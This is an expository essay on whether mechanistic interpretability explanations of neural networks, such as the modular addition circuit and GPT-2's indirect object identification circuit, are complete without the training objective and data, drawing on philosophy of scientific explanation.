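# Whether mechanistic interpretability can explain neural networks without the training objective and data

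## Trained networks and what mechanistic interpretability explains

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that explains how a neural network arrives at its outputs by examining the computation inside it. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers choose an automatic procedure, called training, that adjusts the weights until the network does well at some task. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. Researchers in the field try to reverse-engineer those mechanisms from the finished network.

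Mechanistic interpretability explains a trained network by describing its parts and how they work together. Its explanations seldom mention the training procedure, and researchers disagree about whether that omission matters.

### What goes into a trained network

The architecture is one of four ingredients of a trained network. It fixes the layers, their sizes and the operations that connect them. Modern language models use an architecture called the transformer, which alternates two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions in the input, for instance from one word to a later one. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers transform the information at each position separately. Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, from which later layers take their input.

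The training data are the examples on which the network trains, and their source is called the training distribution. The training objective is the quantity that training adjusts the network to minimise or maximise. It is usually a loss, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are. For a language model, the loss is high when the network gave a low probability to the word that came next.

The last ingredients are the learning rule, or optimiser, and the starting weights. In stochastic gradient descent, the best-known optimiser, the computer takes a small batch of examples, works out which direction to move each weight to lower the loss on that batch, and moves it a short way. The starting weights are normally random, so two runs with the same architecture, data and objective can begin and end with different weights. A network's training history consists of the objective, data, optimiser,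 starting weights and sequence of updates.

Training changes a network's weights thousands or millions of times. When someone runs the finished network, the weights stay fixed. Each layer computes intermediate numbers called activations, which differ from one input to the next, and the network then produces an output. Running the network does not use the training objective, data or optimiser, so a copy of the weights gives the same outputs on a machine that has never stored the training data.

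### Features, circuits and the methods for finding them

Sharkey and colleagues break reverse engineering into three steps: divide the network into parts, form hypotheses about what the parts do, and test the hypotheses. Most of the field's terms are used in one of these steps.

A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes in its activations. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, give the example of a curve detector in a vision network, which responds to images that contain a curve. Single neurons commonly respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features as directions in the space of a layer's activations. A layer with 500 units has a 500-dimensional activation space, and a feature can be a direction in it that doesn't line up with any single unit. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*,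 add a causal condition to the predictive one. A feature for a concept should predict when the concept is present, and changing the feature should change the associated behaviour.

The sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding such directions. It is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite the activations of the first as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary, often several times larger than the number of units in the layer. If h is the original activation, ĥ the reconstruction and z the list of amounts in which the dictionary entries appear, the usual loss is

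‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · (the sum of the sizes of the entries of z).

The first term penalises bad reconstructions, the second penalises using many entries at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers then label each entry by looking at the inputs on which it is most active. The label is a hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues warn that many of the extracted features may be illusory or play no causal role.

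A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a computation. A simple example is the induction circuit, which researchers first described in a small two-layer transformer. Given the sequence A B C A B, it predicts C. Each attention layer consists of several heads working in parallel. One head copies information about each item to the position after it, so the position of C holds information about the B before it. At the second B, a head in the next layer finds the position with that information and raises the score for C.

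To test whether a component matters, a researcher can interfere with it. Ablation replaces a component's activation by zero, by its average or by its value on another input, and the researcher records what changes in the output. Activation patching is a version with a carefully chosen replacement. Suppose that a head seems to carry the name of the city in a sentence about Paris. The researcher runs the network on the same sentence about Rome, copies the head's activation from that run, and inserts it into the run on Paris while everything else proceeds normally. If M is some measure of the output, such as the score of the right answer minus the score of a wrong one, the effect of the component is

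M(normal run) − M(patched run).

A large difference is evidence that the component contributes to the behaviour on that input, but it isn't enough to determine what the component computes. That requires an account of the whole computation, and complete accounts exist mostly for very small networks.

### A worked case: addition modulo 113

A standard example of these small networks comes from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), in which Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained transformers to add modulo 113. In this arithmetic, the count starts again from zero whenever it reaches 113, as on a clock with 113 hours. For example, 50 + 80 gives 17, because 130 is 17 more than 113.

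Their main network had a single transformer layer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, or about 3,800 pairs. They computed the loss from the network's prediction at the final position, after the equals sign. They used AdamW, a variant of gradient descent, with strong weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every update. After about 10,000 passes through the data, the network correctly answered nearly all the pairs outside its training set.

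For each pair a and b, the network produces 113 scores, one for every candidate answer c, and its answer is the candidate with the highest score. Nanda and colleagues found that the network computes these scores using trigonometric functions at a few frequencies w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number. In their main network, the values of k that mattered were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For each of these frequencies, the computation goes as follows.

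1. The embedding matrix, the first set of weights that an input meets, turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into the cosine and sine of the sum, using the identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. The output weights compute, for every candidate c, the quantity cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).

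The score for c is a weighted sum of these last terms over the five frequencies. Step 2 is the hard one because it multiplies a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b, which adding and rescaling can't do. Step 3 needs only adding and rescaling, since cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants for each c and can be stored in the weights.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains without formulas that the network represents numbers as rotations and composes the rotations. A dial with 113 notches illustrates this. At frequency k, each number n sits at notch k × n, counted round the dial as many times as necessary. If k = 14, the number 50 sits at notch 700, which is notch 22 after six full turns, and 80 sits at notch 1,120, which is notch 103 after nine. Turning the dial by 22 notches and then by 103 brings it to 125, which is notch 12 after one full turn. The answer,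 17, sits at notch 14 × 17 = 238, which is also notch 12 after two full turns.

The number 50 has cosine 0.341 and sine 0.940, and 80 has cosine 0.849 and sine −0.528. By the identity for the cosine of a sum, the cosine of the combined angle is 0.341 × 0.849 − 0.940 × (−0.528), or about 0.786, which is the cosine of the angle at notch 12.

In practice, one dial is not enough to single out the correct answer, 17. The answer 25 sits at notch 11 of the same dial, right beside the correct position, and its cosine term is 0.998, compared with 1 for 17. The other frequencies separate the two answers. The table shows cos(w(130−c)) for 17, its neighbour 18, and 25. It gives all five terms equal weight, although each frequency has its own weight in the trained network.

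| Frequency k | c = 17 | c = 18 | c = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1.00 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Sum | 5.00 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

For c = 17, 130 − 17 is 113, so every wave peaks, whatever its frequency. For every other answer, the waves are out of phase and partly cancel.

Part of Nanda and colleagues' evidence that the network works this way is observational. The matrix that turns MLP activations into scores is almost entirely a combination of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The remainder has less than 0.55% of the matrix's size. When they projected the MLP activations onto those directions, the result closely matched the cosine or sine of w(a+b), with 93% to 98% of the variance explained. For 433 of the 512 individual neurons, a simple polynomial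 in the sines and cosines of one frequency explained over 85% of the variance.

The rest of the evidence comes from ablations. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss sharply, while removing other frequencies did no harm. Deleting everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%. Removing the ten directions from the MLP's output raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than assigning all 113 answers equal probability. Replacing the activations of the 433 well-approximated neurons with the polynomials raised the loss by only 3% and did not change accuracy.

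This is about the strongest evidence for a mechanism in the field, though it does not quite describe every weight. A clean version of the algorithm outperforms the network, so the network must contain something besides the algorithm, and 79 neurons fell short of the 85% mark. The analysis also took a great deal of manual work on a network that performs only one task. Nanda and colleagues say that larger models, with more circuits and harder tasks, would need automated methods.

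The explanation covers the embedding, the five frequencies, the products and the final sum, but not the loss, the 3,800 training pairs, AdamW or the weight decay. A reader can follow it from input to answer without knowing that the network was trained. However, it does not explain some facts about the network, such as why it uses these five frequencies. Training could also have produced a different algorithm. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024), later researchers named this one the "clock" and found that transformers can learn an alternative, the "pizza".

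### Where the field draws its border

Mechanistic interpretability excludes training history partly by definition. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define it as the study of a network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that people can understand, a definition that does not include training. The account of the addition network is exemplary by that standard.

Sharkey and colleagues define the field differently, as the study of the mechanisms that underlie generalisation. They assign influence functions, which estimate how a network would change if one training example counted for slightly more, to an older line of interpretability research. But their definition still requires some knowledge of the training data. A network generalises when it succeeds on inputs outside its training set, so researchers can't tell whether a mechanism serves generalisation or memorisation without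 knowing which inputs were in that set, even if only to exclude them.

The survey by Barez and colleagues draws the most explicit boundary around mechanistic analysis. They require that it engage with the network's internals, such as its activations, components or weights, and that it support causal claims by intervening on them. They exclude training data attribution, which traces a behaviour to the training examples behind it, because many of these methods ignore the computation between the data and the behaviour. They still give it a section because researchers increasingly use the two together, studying the internals for clues about where a behaviour came from and searching the training data to check them.

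Learning dynamics, the study of how a network changes during training, also has its own section in the survey, but it is less clearly separate from mechanistic interpretability. A researcher can save copies of a network at intervals, follow a circuit from one copy to the next, and restart training from a saved copy with one factor changed. Such work examines internals and intervenes, even though its subject is the training history. Nanda and colleagues did something similar when they used the algorithm they had found in the trained network to track the circuit's growth. Still, Barez and colleagues observe that most interpretability research treats the trained model as static, but they also report that Naomi Saphra, one of the survey's authors, argued in 2023 that researchers can fully understand a model's internals only in light of how they developed.

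Researchers can use a rule about which methods count as mechanistic to label their work, but not to judge whether an explanation that follows the rule leaves anything out. For example, the rule doesn't settle whether someone who had a full account of the addition network, down to the last neuron, but knew nothing about its loss, data or optimiser would have a complete explanation.

One view is that the weights are enough to explain a network, because together with the architecture they determine its output for every input. A second view is that the training history explains why the network developed a particular circuit but is not needed to explain how the circuit works. Saphra holds a third view, that even an explanation of how the circuit works is incomplete without the history, because someone who studies only the final weights may be wrong about what the structures in them are for.

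## What it would mean for an explanation to be complete

Interpretability researchers usually call an explanation complete when it includes every component that the network uses for a task. Philosophers of science more often call an explanation complete when it includes everything relevant to the question someone asked. An explanation can meet either standard without meeting the other. Interpretability researchers also use a weaker standard, faithfulness, and a few have tried a stricter one, mathematical proof.

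### Faithfulness

An explanation is faithful to a network when it reproduces the network's behaviour on a stated distribution of inputs. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) measured faithfulness in *Interpretability in the Wild*, a study of GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The model had to supply the next word of unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so the researchers called the task indirect object identification.

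They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. For each sentence, they subtracted the model's score for the wrong name from its score for the right one. Over 100,000 sentences, this difference averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time. But the probability of the right name averaged only 49%, because much of the rest went to words that were neither name. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), where the model had to supply the expected name, its accuracy was 79.7%.

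Wang and colleagues traced the preference for the right name to a circuit of 26 heads, which they sorted into seven classes, three of which matter most. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. At the end of the sentence, S-inhibition heads (S for subject) pass this information to the name mover heads, which then attend less to "John". The name mover heads copy whichever name they attend to most, which is now "Mary".

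To see how well these heads do on their own, the researchers replaced the output of every other head by its average on similar sentences with three unrelated names. The averages preserve the grammar of the sentence but lose the information about which name occurs twice. If F(M) is the average score difference for the whole model and F(C) the average for the circuit alone, the gap between them was

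|F(M) − F(C)| = 0.46.

That is 13% of 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.

This figure holds for sentences from the 15 templates. Since the circuit relies on detecting a repeated name, Wang and colleagues guessed that repeating both names would cause errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, and the model rated the wrong name more likely 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%. The successful guess is evidence for the circuit, although the researchers admit that someone could have found the weakness without knowing the circuit. They also found the S-inhibition heads attending to the second "Mary", which their account of the circuit does not cover.

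### Circuit completeness

A circuit can be faithful and still leave out components that the model uses. Wang and colleagues discovered this when they disabled all the name mover heads and the score difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had taken over the copying. They named the eight most influential of these heads backup name movers.

They illustrate the general problem with a model that contains two identical circuits side by side, either of which is enough for the task. A researcher who finds only one of them has a perfectly faithful explanation that misses half the machinery. To rule out such cases, Wang and colleagues require the circuit and the model to go on behaving alike when someone damages both in the same way. Let K be any set of components from the circuit C, and let C \ K and M \ K be the circuit and the model with K removed. The circuit is complete if

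|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| is small for every subset K of C.

In the twin circuits example, let C be the circuit the researcher found, and let K be all of C. Then C \ K is empty and can't do the task, while M \ K still contains the twin and does the task well. The difference in performance is large, so C is incomplete.

A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so the researchers sampled. Their circuit passed when they removed random subsets and when they removed one whole class of heads at a time. Then they used a greedy search, which builds up the subset K one component at a time to make the difference between the circuit and the model as large as possible. This search found subsets for which the two differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score.

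The circuit is therefore incomplete by the definition, because a single bad subset is enough to fail. It is less clear how much this matters, since the subsets the search found mostly mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers couldn't interpret them. Removing such an odd mix of heads also puts the model in a state that never occurs in ordinary use. Still, something outside the 26 heads must account for the difference, and the study doesn't describe it.

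Wang and colleagues also built a simpler circuit without the backup heads and a few others. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, but it did visibly worse on the easier tests, in which the researchers removed random subsets or whole classes of heads.

Including the whole model in C makes completeness in this sense easy to achieve, because C \ K and M \ K are then the same and the difference is always zero. Wang and colleagues therefore also require minimality, meaning that each component must make a noticeable difference once suitable other components are removed. All the heads in their circuit met this requirement, though for some the effect was only about 1% of the original score.

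The definition also depends on what the researcher counts as a component. Wang and colleagues counted only attention heads and left the MLP layers intact when testing the circuit. But the model could no longer do the task when they removed every MLP layer after the first, so even a circuit that passed the test for all 67 million subsets would not have explained what those layers do.

### Proofs of accuracy

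Wang and colleagues estimated averages from samples. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to use explanations of networks to prove guarantees about how well the networks perform. They trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to pick out the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks had one layer, one attention head and no MLP, and averaged 99.92% accuracy.

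The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. If the input is 12, 50, 3 and 47, the number 50 receives about 40 times as much attention as 47 and nearly all of the total, so the head mostly copies 50.

A proof in this setting has two parts. One is a calculation that takes the weights and produces a number b. The other is an argument that, whatever the weights are, the network's accuracy over all possible inputs is at least b. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, and the researchers gave them all equal probability. They measured a proof's length roughly by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation, and its tightness by how close b came to the true accuracy.

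| Proof | Knowledge of the mechanism that it uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | None | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | The separate paths through the network; the order of the numbers hardly matters | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | Also that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

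The brute-force proof runs the network on every input. The cubic proof replaces most inputs with simpler ones that contain at most three different numbers. Gross and colleagues show that if the network is right on all the simpler inputs made from a given input, it is right on that input too. The work then grows with the cube of the number of possible values. The sub-cubic proofs save more work by grouping all numbers well below the maximum and assuming the worst case for them.

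Wang and colleagues set the components outside their circuit to average values, but a proof has to set whatever the explanation doesn't cover to the values that would reduce accuracy most. Otherwise the result would not be a guarantee. This is why shorter proofs give weaker guarantees. The networks are right 99.92% of the time, but the short explanation alone guarantees an accuracy of only 70.2%.

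Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and found this trade-off between length and tightness across them. They also found that the trade-off depends on the quality of the explanation. Proofs that treat attention as depending only on size gave tighter guarantees in networks where that description was more accurate, even when the length stayed the same.

Small errors were the main obstacle. The researchers approximated several matrices separately, and each approximation was good, but the proof had to allow for the errors combining in the worst possible way. The resulting bound on the error was orders of magnitude too large, so the guarantee was worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, humanly understandable reason why such errors don't build up in practice. If they are right, the difficulty will be worse in networks with many layers.

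The brute-force proof gives the best guarantee of what the network does but no understanding of how it does it, so certainty about a network's behavior is different from an explanation of it. The proofs use only the weights, not the training history, and the argument covers any network with the same architecture, even one whose weights somebody typed in by hand.

### How much a complete explanation must include

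Around 1980, the philosopher Peter Railton introduced the idea of an ideal explanatory text, which would contain every cause of an event, every step between those causes and the event, and the laws that connect them. Nobody could write such a text, and on Railton's view an actual explanation gives only some information about it.

Railton's ideal text for why GPT-2 outputs the word "Mary" would include every weight and activation, every update during training, the people who wrote the training data and the physics of the chips. By that standard, an explanation that omits the training history is incomplete, but so is one that omits the chips, and few people would consider that a flaw in a circuit explanation. Because the ideal text includes everything, we can't use it to decide whether the training history belongs in an explanation of a network.

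Bas van Fraassen and Peter Lipton proposed ways to narrow down what an explanation must include. For van Fraassen, an explanation answers a question of the form "why this rather than that?", even if the speaker leaves the alternative unstated. Lipton held that to explain why one thing happened rather than another, one must point to a difference in their causal histories. His example was his three-year-old son, who said that he had thrown his food on the floor because he was full. Being full explains why he threw the food rather than eating it, but not why he threw it rather than leaving it on his plate.

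Wang and colleagues compared GPT-2's scores for the right name and the wrong one. Their circuit therefore helps to explain why the model gave "Mary" a higher score than "John", but not why it gave "Mary" a higher score than "the" or "him", even though about half the probability went to words other than the right name. Someone who wants to explain the second comparison will find the circuit incomplete because the study measured a different one, not because heads are missing from the circuit.

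In *Are More Details Better?* (2020), Carl Craver and David Kaplan answered critics who had accused philosophers who favour mechanistic explanation of believing that every added detail improves an explanation. They replied that an explanation is complete when it covers the details relevant to the particular fact it is meant to explain. *How and when are topological explanations complete mechanistic explanations?* (Krickel, de Bruin and Douw, 2023) develops this view, making completeness relative to a contrast. Irrelevant details are a fault. *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (Baumgartner and Casini, 2025) quotes Craver's earlier formula that a good explanation describes "all and only" the relevant components and their organisation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver also accepts that an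 ideally complete explanation would often be very unwieldy.

Krickel and colleagues apply the view to Alzheimer's disease. Misfolded proteins are part of the disease, but they don't explain why some patients have cognitive deficits at a given time and others don't. In the research they discuss, patients had poorer cognitive scores when the normally best-connected regions of their brains had become less central to the brain's network. This evidence is only correlational so far. If the connection turns out to be causal, the loss of centrality could completely explain the difference between patients without describing any molecules.

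The same information can explain one fact and fail to explain another. Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, imagine that Anna heats a balloon with a hairdryer until it pops. The ideal gas law, pV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, and together with the fact that Anna heated the balloon, it explains why the balloon popped. It can't explain why gases expand when heated, because it only describes that fact more precisely, and an explanation would have to refer to the gas's molecules.

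Siegel and Craver attribute much of the confusion to not separating two kinds of explanation. A constitutive explanation explains what a system does by describing its parts, their activities and their organisation. An etiological explanation explains a fact by describing the earlier causes that brought it about. In their example, a physiologist can explain how the kidney regulates the concentration of the blood by describing how its parts work together now. An embryologist can describe how those parts developed, and an evolutionary biologist how natural selection shaped them. Leaving out how the parts developed doesn't make the physiologist's account defective.

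All this assumes that researchers can tell which details are relevant. In *The Completeness of Mechanistic Explanations*, Baetu (2015) objects that philosophers had not said how to demonstrate completeness, and proposes using simulations to check whether the known parts of a mechanism are sufficient for the phenomenon. Nanda and colleagues did a comparable check by replacing most of the addition network's neurons with formulas, and the network worked almost as well. Such a check covers only phenomena that a simulation of the finished mechanism can reproduce, which do not include how the mechanism came about.

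### Matching the network's own steps

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) propose a standard called explanatory faithfulness, which combines the engineers' measurements with the philosophers' concern for what an explanation is about. Suppose an explanation E predicts an intermediate result sᵢ for each layer i of a network, and the network's actual activations at that layer are xᵢ. E is explanatorily faithful to the network over a distribution D to the extent that each sᵢ closely matches xᵢ for inputs from D.

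Ordinary faithfulness concerns only outputs. A table of all 12,769 sums modulo 113 would be faithful to the addition network in that sense, except for the few pairs the network gets wrong. It would not be explanatorily faithful, because nothing in it corresponds to the rotations in the middle of the network. The clock and the pizza, the two algorithms that transformers can learn for this task, pose a subtler version of the same problem. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes both as simple, interpretable algorithms built on circular structures in the embedding. Both give the right answers, so a researcher has to look at the intermediate steps to find out which one a network uses.

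The definition relies on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the ur-explanation, the idealised explanation of the network's behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. Like Railton's ideal text, it is something that actual explanations approach, but it covers only the network itself and leaves out the training data, the optimiser and the chips.

A full list of a network's weights, with instructions for running them, would match every activation exactly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't regard that as understanding, because researchers already know every weight and still don't understand the system. They hold that a good explanation compresses what it explains in a way that helps people grasp it. Compression alone isn't enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. Explanatory faithfulness therefore measures only whether an explanation is true to the network,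 and people still have to judge whether it is useful.

Their view of what needs explaining is wider than this definition. They write that researchers want to explain how, and in which ways, networks generalise. They describe generalising as using regularities in the training data to solve a task on unseen data. Establishing that a network generalises in this sense requires knowing something about its training data, which comparing activations with predictions does not.

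### Four questions about one network

If completeness depends on what is being explained, calling an explanation of a network complete has no definite meaning until we say which fact it explains. Four questions cover most of what people want to know.

1. Why did this network give this output on this input? (the output question)
2. How does this network compute this function? (the computation question)
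3. Why does this network have this mechanism? (the origin question)
4. Why do networks trained in this way tend to have this mechanism? (the tendency question)

The computation question calls for a constitutive explanation. The origin question calls for an etiological explanation of a single network, and the tendency question calls for one of a whole class of networks. The output question calls for both kinds, because the input is an earlier cause of the output and the mechanism connects the two. Zhao (2026) draws similar distinctions in *From Approximation to Emergence*, separating the problem of why training selects one solution among many from that of what functions a network could represent, and treating internal mechanisms as a further topic.

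The output question has an unusually good answer for the addition network, and the relevant details depend on which alternative answer we compare. Suppose we ask why the network, given 50 and 80, answered 17 rather than 25. If all five frequencies count equally, frequencies 35 and 52 account for about 95% of the difference between the two scores, and frequencies 14 and 42 contribute almost nothing. If we ask instead why it answered 17 rather than 18, frequency 42 matters a good deal, and only frequency 14 contributes little.

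The computation question also has a good answer, which consists of the embedding, the products of sines and cosines, and the final sum. With that one answer, anyone can answer the output question for any of the 12,769 pairs. The algorithm leaves a small part of the network undescribed, but more work on the weights could in principle fill that gap.

No amount of such work would reveal why the network uses its particular five frequencies. The trigonometric identities hold for every whole number k from 1 to 56, so the algorithm gives no reason to expect these five. Answering this origin question would require following the training run from its random starting weights. *Clustering and Alignment* describes the training dynamics behind such algorithms as an open problem, even though researchers understand the algorithms.

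Researchers have a partial answer to the tendency question. Networks of this kind first memorise their training pairs and fail on all others, then succeed on the others only much later in training, a delay known as grokking. Barez and colleagues report an explanation by Varma and colleagues, in which a circuit that memorises competes with a circuit that generalises. Weight decay eventually favours the generalising circuit because it can produce strong scores with smaller weights. The explanation correctly predicted two further effects, so it has some support beyond the facts that prompted it.

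The explanation of why memorisation gives way to generalisation contains no sines or cosines, and it would apply just as well to any other generalising circuit that needed only small weights. Someone who knew only this explanation would not know how the network adds. They also wouldn't know why it uses these five frequencies, since the competition between memorising and generalising doesn't favour one set of frequencies over another.

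The explanations of the other networks in this section have similar gaps. All 151 of Gross and colleagues' transformers learned to attend to the larger numbers and copy them, which establishes a tendency but doesn't explain it. An explanation would have to be about training. Gross and colleagues cite a result of this kind, Nichani and colleagues' proof that gradient descent creates induction heads in a much simplified transformer.

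In GPT-2, the description of the backup name movers helps answer the computation question, but it doesn't explain why the model has spare heads. Wang and colleagues suspect the cause is dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. They didn't test this, which would require training models with and without dropout and comparing the results.

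Almost everyone would agree that the origin and tendency questions require facts about training. The dispute is over whether the weights are enough to answer the output and computation questions.

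## The argument that the trained weights are enough

The case for answering the output and computation questions without mentioning training has two premises and a conclusion.

1. A trained network's output depends only on its input and its weights.
2. Anything that makes no further difference to the output once the weights are fixed is irrelevant to the network's behaviour.
3. So the training history adds nothing to an explanation of the network's behaviour.

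In symbols, the premise about outputs is

P(y | x, weights, history) = P(y | x, weights).

The left side is the probability that the network produces the output y, given the input x, the weights and the whole training history. The right side leaves out the history, and the two sides are equal. The equation uses probabilities because most chatbots pick each word at random according to probabilities the network computes, so the same input can lead to different outputs. It treats the architecture and the rule for picking words as given. When such an equation holds, philosophers say that the weights screen off the history from the output, meaning that anyone who already knows the input and the weights learns nothing more about the output from the training history.

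The equation is hard to dispute for a network that has stopped learning, because training can affect later outputs only through the weights. A researcher could demonstrate this with the network that adds modulo 113 by training a second network on a different set of pairs and then overwriting its weights with the original's. The two networks would have different histories but give identical scores for all 12,769 pairs.

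The premise about irrelevance is easier to doubt, because it is a claim about explanation and not about networks.

### Conditional irrelevance

The best support for that premise comes from Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*. On his view, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y, where an intervention is a change imposed from outside that can affect Y only through X. He uses this idea to define when an explanation can ignore a cause. Let E be the fact to be explained. Y is irrelevant to E conditional on X when

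- some interventions on X would change E,
- some interventions on Y would change E, and
- after an intervention has fixed X, no change to Y that is consistent with that value of X would change E.

The pressure of a gas in a sealed container depends on its temperature and on the positions and speeds of its molecules. But when the temperature and volume are fixed, rearranging the molecules in ways that fit those values almost never changes the pressure. An explanation of the pressure can therefore cite the temperature and ignore the individual molecules.

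The weights and the training history fit this definition well. Changing the weights changes the output, and so does changing the training data, because it leads to different weights. But once an intervention overwrites the weights and fixes them, the training history makes no difference to the output. The definition fits better here than it does for the gas, where a few rare arrangements of the molecules are exceptions.

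However, Woodward's conclusion is weaker than the argument's. He holds that an explanation in terms of X is no worse than one in terms of Y, not that it is better. Given conditional irrelevance, then, researchers can leave out the history, but including it isn't a mistake.

Woodward also had a different kind of case in mind, such as the temperature of a gas and the motion of its molecules. These are a coarse and a fine description of the same gas at the same moment, whereas training happens before the network runs. In a simple chain of causes, each link screens off everything before it. Once the activations leaving GPT-2's last layer are fixed, for example, the output no longer depends on the duplicate token heads, which detect the repeated name several layers earlier. If screening off were enough to make something irrelevant, these heads and the sentence GPT-2 was completing would both be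 irrelevant to its choice of "Mary", which nobody who studies circuits would accept.

A defender of the argument can reply that the last layer's activations screen off the earlier layers for only one input, whereas the weights screen off the training history for every input. The weights are also in place before an input arrives, so they are a natural starting point for explaining what happens next. Rabiza (2024) starts in the same place in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*. Philosophers often describe mechanisms as running from set-up conditions to termination conditions. For a network that recognises images, Rabiza counts setting the parameters among the set-up conditions, and the mechanism terminates when the network outputs a probability for each class.

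This boundary is reasonable, but screening off alone doesn't justify it. It also depends on first deciding to explain what happens when a finished network runs.

### A network whose weights came up by chance

The philosopher Wesley Salmon introduced the distinction between constitutive and etiological explanation in 1984. He regarded both as ways of fitting a fact into the causal structure of the world. A constitutive explanation of a trained network describes its inner workings, and an etiological one traces its history. Since every trained network has both, it can be hard to tell whether the inner workings or the history explains a given fact about it, but a thought experiment separates the two.

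Suppose someone sets the weights of a small transformer by tossing coins, and every weight happens to match Nanda and colleagues' addition network. That network has roughly 227,000 weights. If a computer stores each as 32 binary digits, the odds against a match are more than 2 to the power of 7 million to one, but it is possible. No measurement of the two networks' weights or activations could then show which one was trained.

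The output and computation questions have the same answers for both networks. The same frequencies favour 17 over 25 in each, and both networks carry out the same trigonometric steps. Every ablation would have the same effect on both. Each step of the arithmetic would be the same even if, as some philosophers would argue, the chance network's activations don't represent numbers.

The origin question has a different answer for each network. The trained network has its mechanism because a particular training run led to it, while the chance network has it only by luck. The tendency question is about trained networks, so it doesn't apply to the chance network. Networks made by coin tosses don't tend to add, so there is no matching question about them.

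So far the thought experiment supports the argument, but some of the words researchers use for behaviour also refer to history. The trained network generalises to pairs that were not in its training set. The chance network gives exactly the same answers, but it has no training set to generalise from.

Whether a network has "memorised" an answer also depends on how it got its weights. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, treat memorisation as a useful null hypothesis about a language model's impressive test results, because the questions may have been in its training data. They compare this to a student who finds the answer key online. If a trained network had stored such an answer, a network with the same weights by chance would retrieve it by the same steps, but only the trained network would have memorised it. The argument that the weights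 are enough therefore applies to a network's answers, but not to every description of them.

### Determining behaviour and explaining it

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's objection to a full list of weights applies here, since the list determines what a network does but doesn't help anyone understand it. Millière and Buckner similarly consider describing a language model as a giant mathematical function to be, on its own, useless for explaining the model's behaviour in specific contexts.

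Woodward makes the general point with an example from physics. Richard Feynman helped create quantum electrodynamics, the theory that describes how electrons behave, yet in the mid-1950s he said that he did not understand why superconductivity occurs. The answer presumably followed from his theory in principle, but physicists could not explain superconductivity until Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer showed what it depends on. Woodward compares this to the difference between claiming that a proof exists and producing the proof. He considers the difference objective, even though human limitations affect which explanations people manage to produce.

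Those who think the weights are enough can accept all of this. They need to claim only that researchers can find the explanation by studying the weights and running the network, not that the list of weights is itself the explanation. Nanda and colleagues found the addition algorithm this way, although no one could have read it off the list.

According to Millière and Buckner, knowing a language model's objective, architecture or size isn't enough to explain its performance either. They call it the "re-description fallacy" to think one can settle what a model is capable of by pointing out that it only predicts the next word, or only multiplies matrices. This criticism applies to both sides of the debate, because next-word prediction is the training objective and matrix multiplication is what the weights are used for.

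However, this defence assumes that the weights contain an explanation that somebody could find and state. In Woodward's examples, explaining is easier because a few variables screen off many others, which can then be ignored. The weights screen off the training history, but there are an enormous number of them. Researchers therefore still need to find a few higher-level variables that screen off most of the detail in the weights.

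In the addition network, the five frequencies come close to doing this, since the network worked almost as well when formulas built from them replaced most of its neurons. Woodward accepts explanations that only come close, because many good ones omit details that make little difference or rarely matter.

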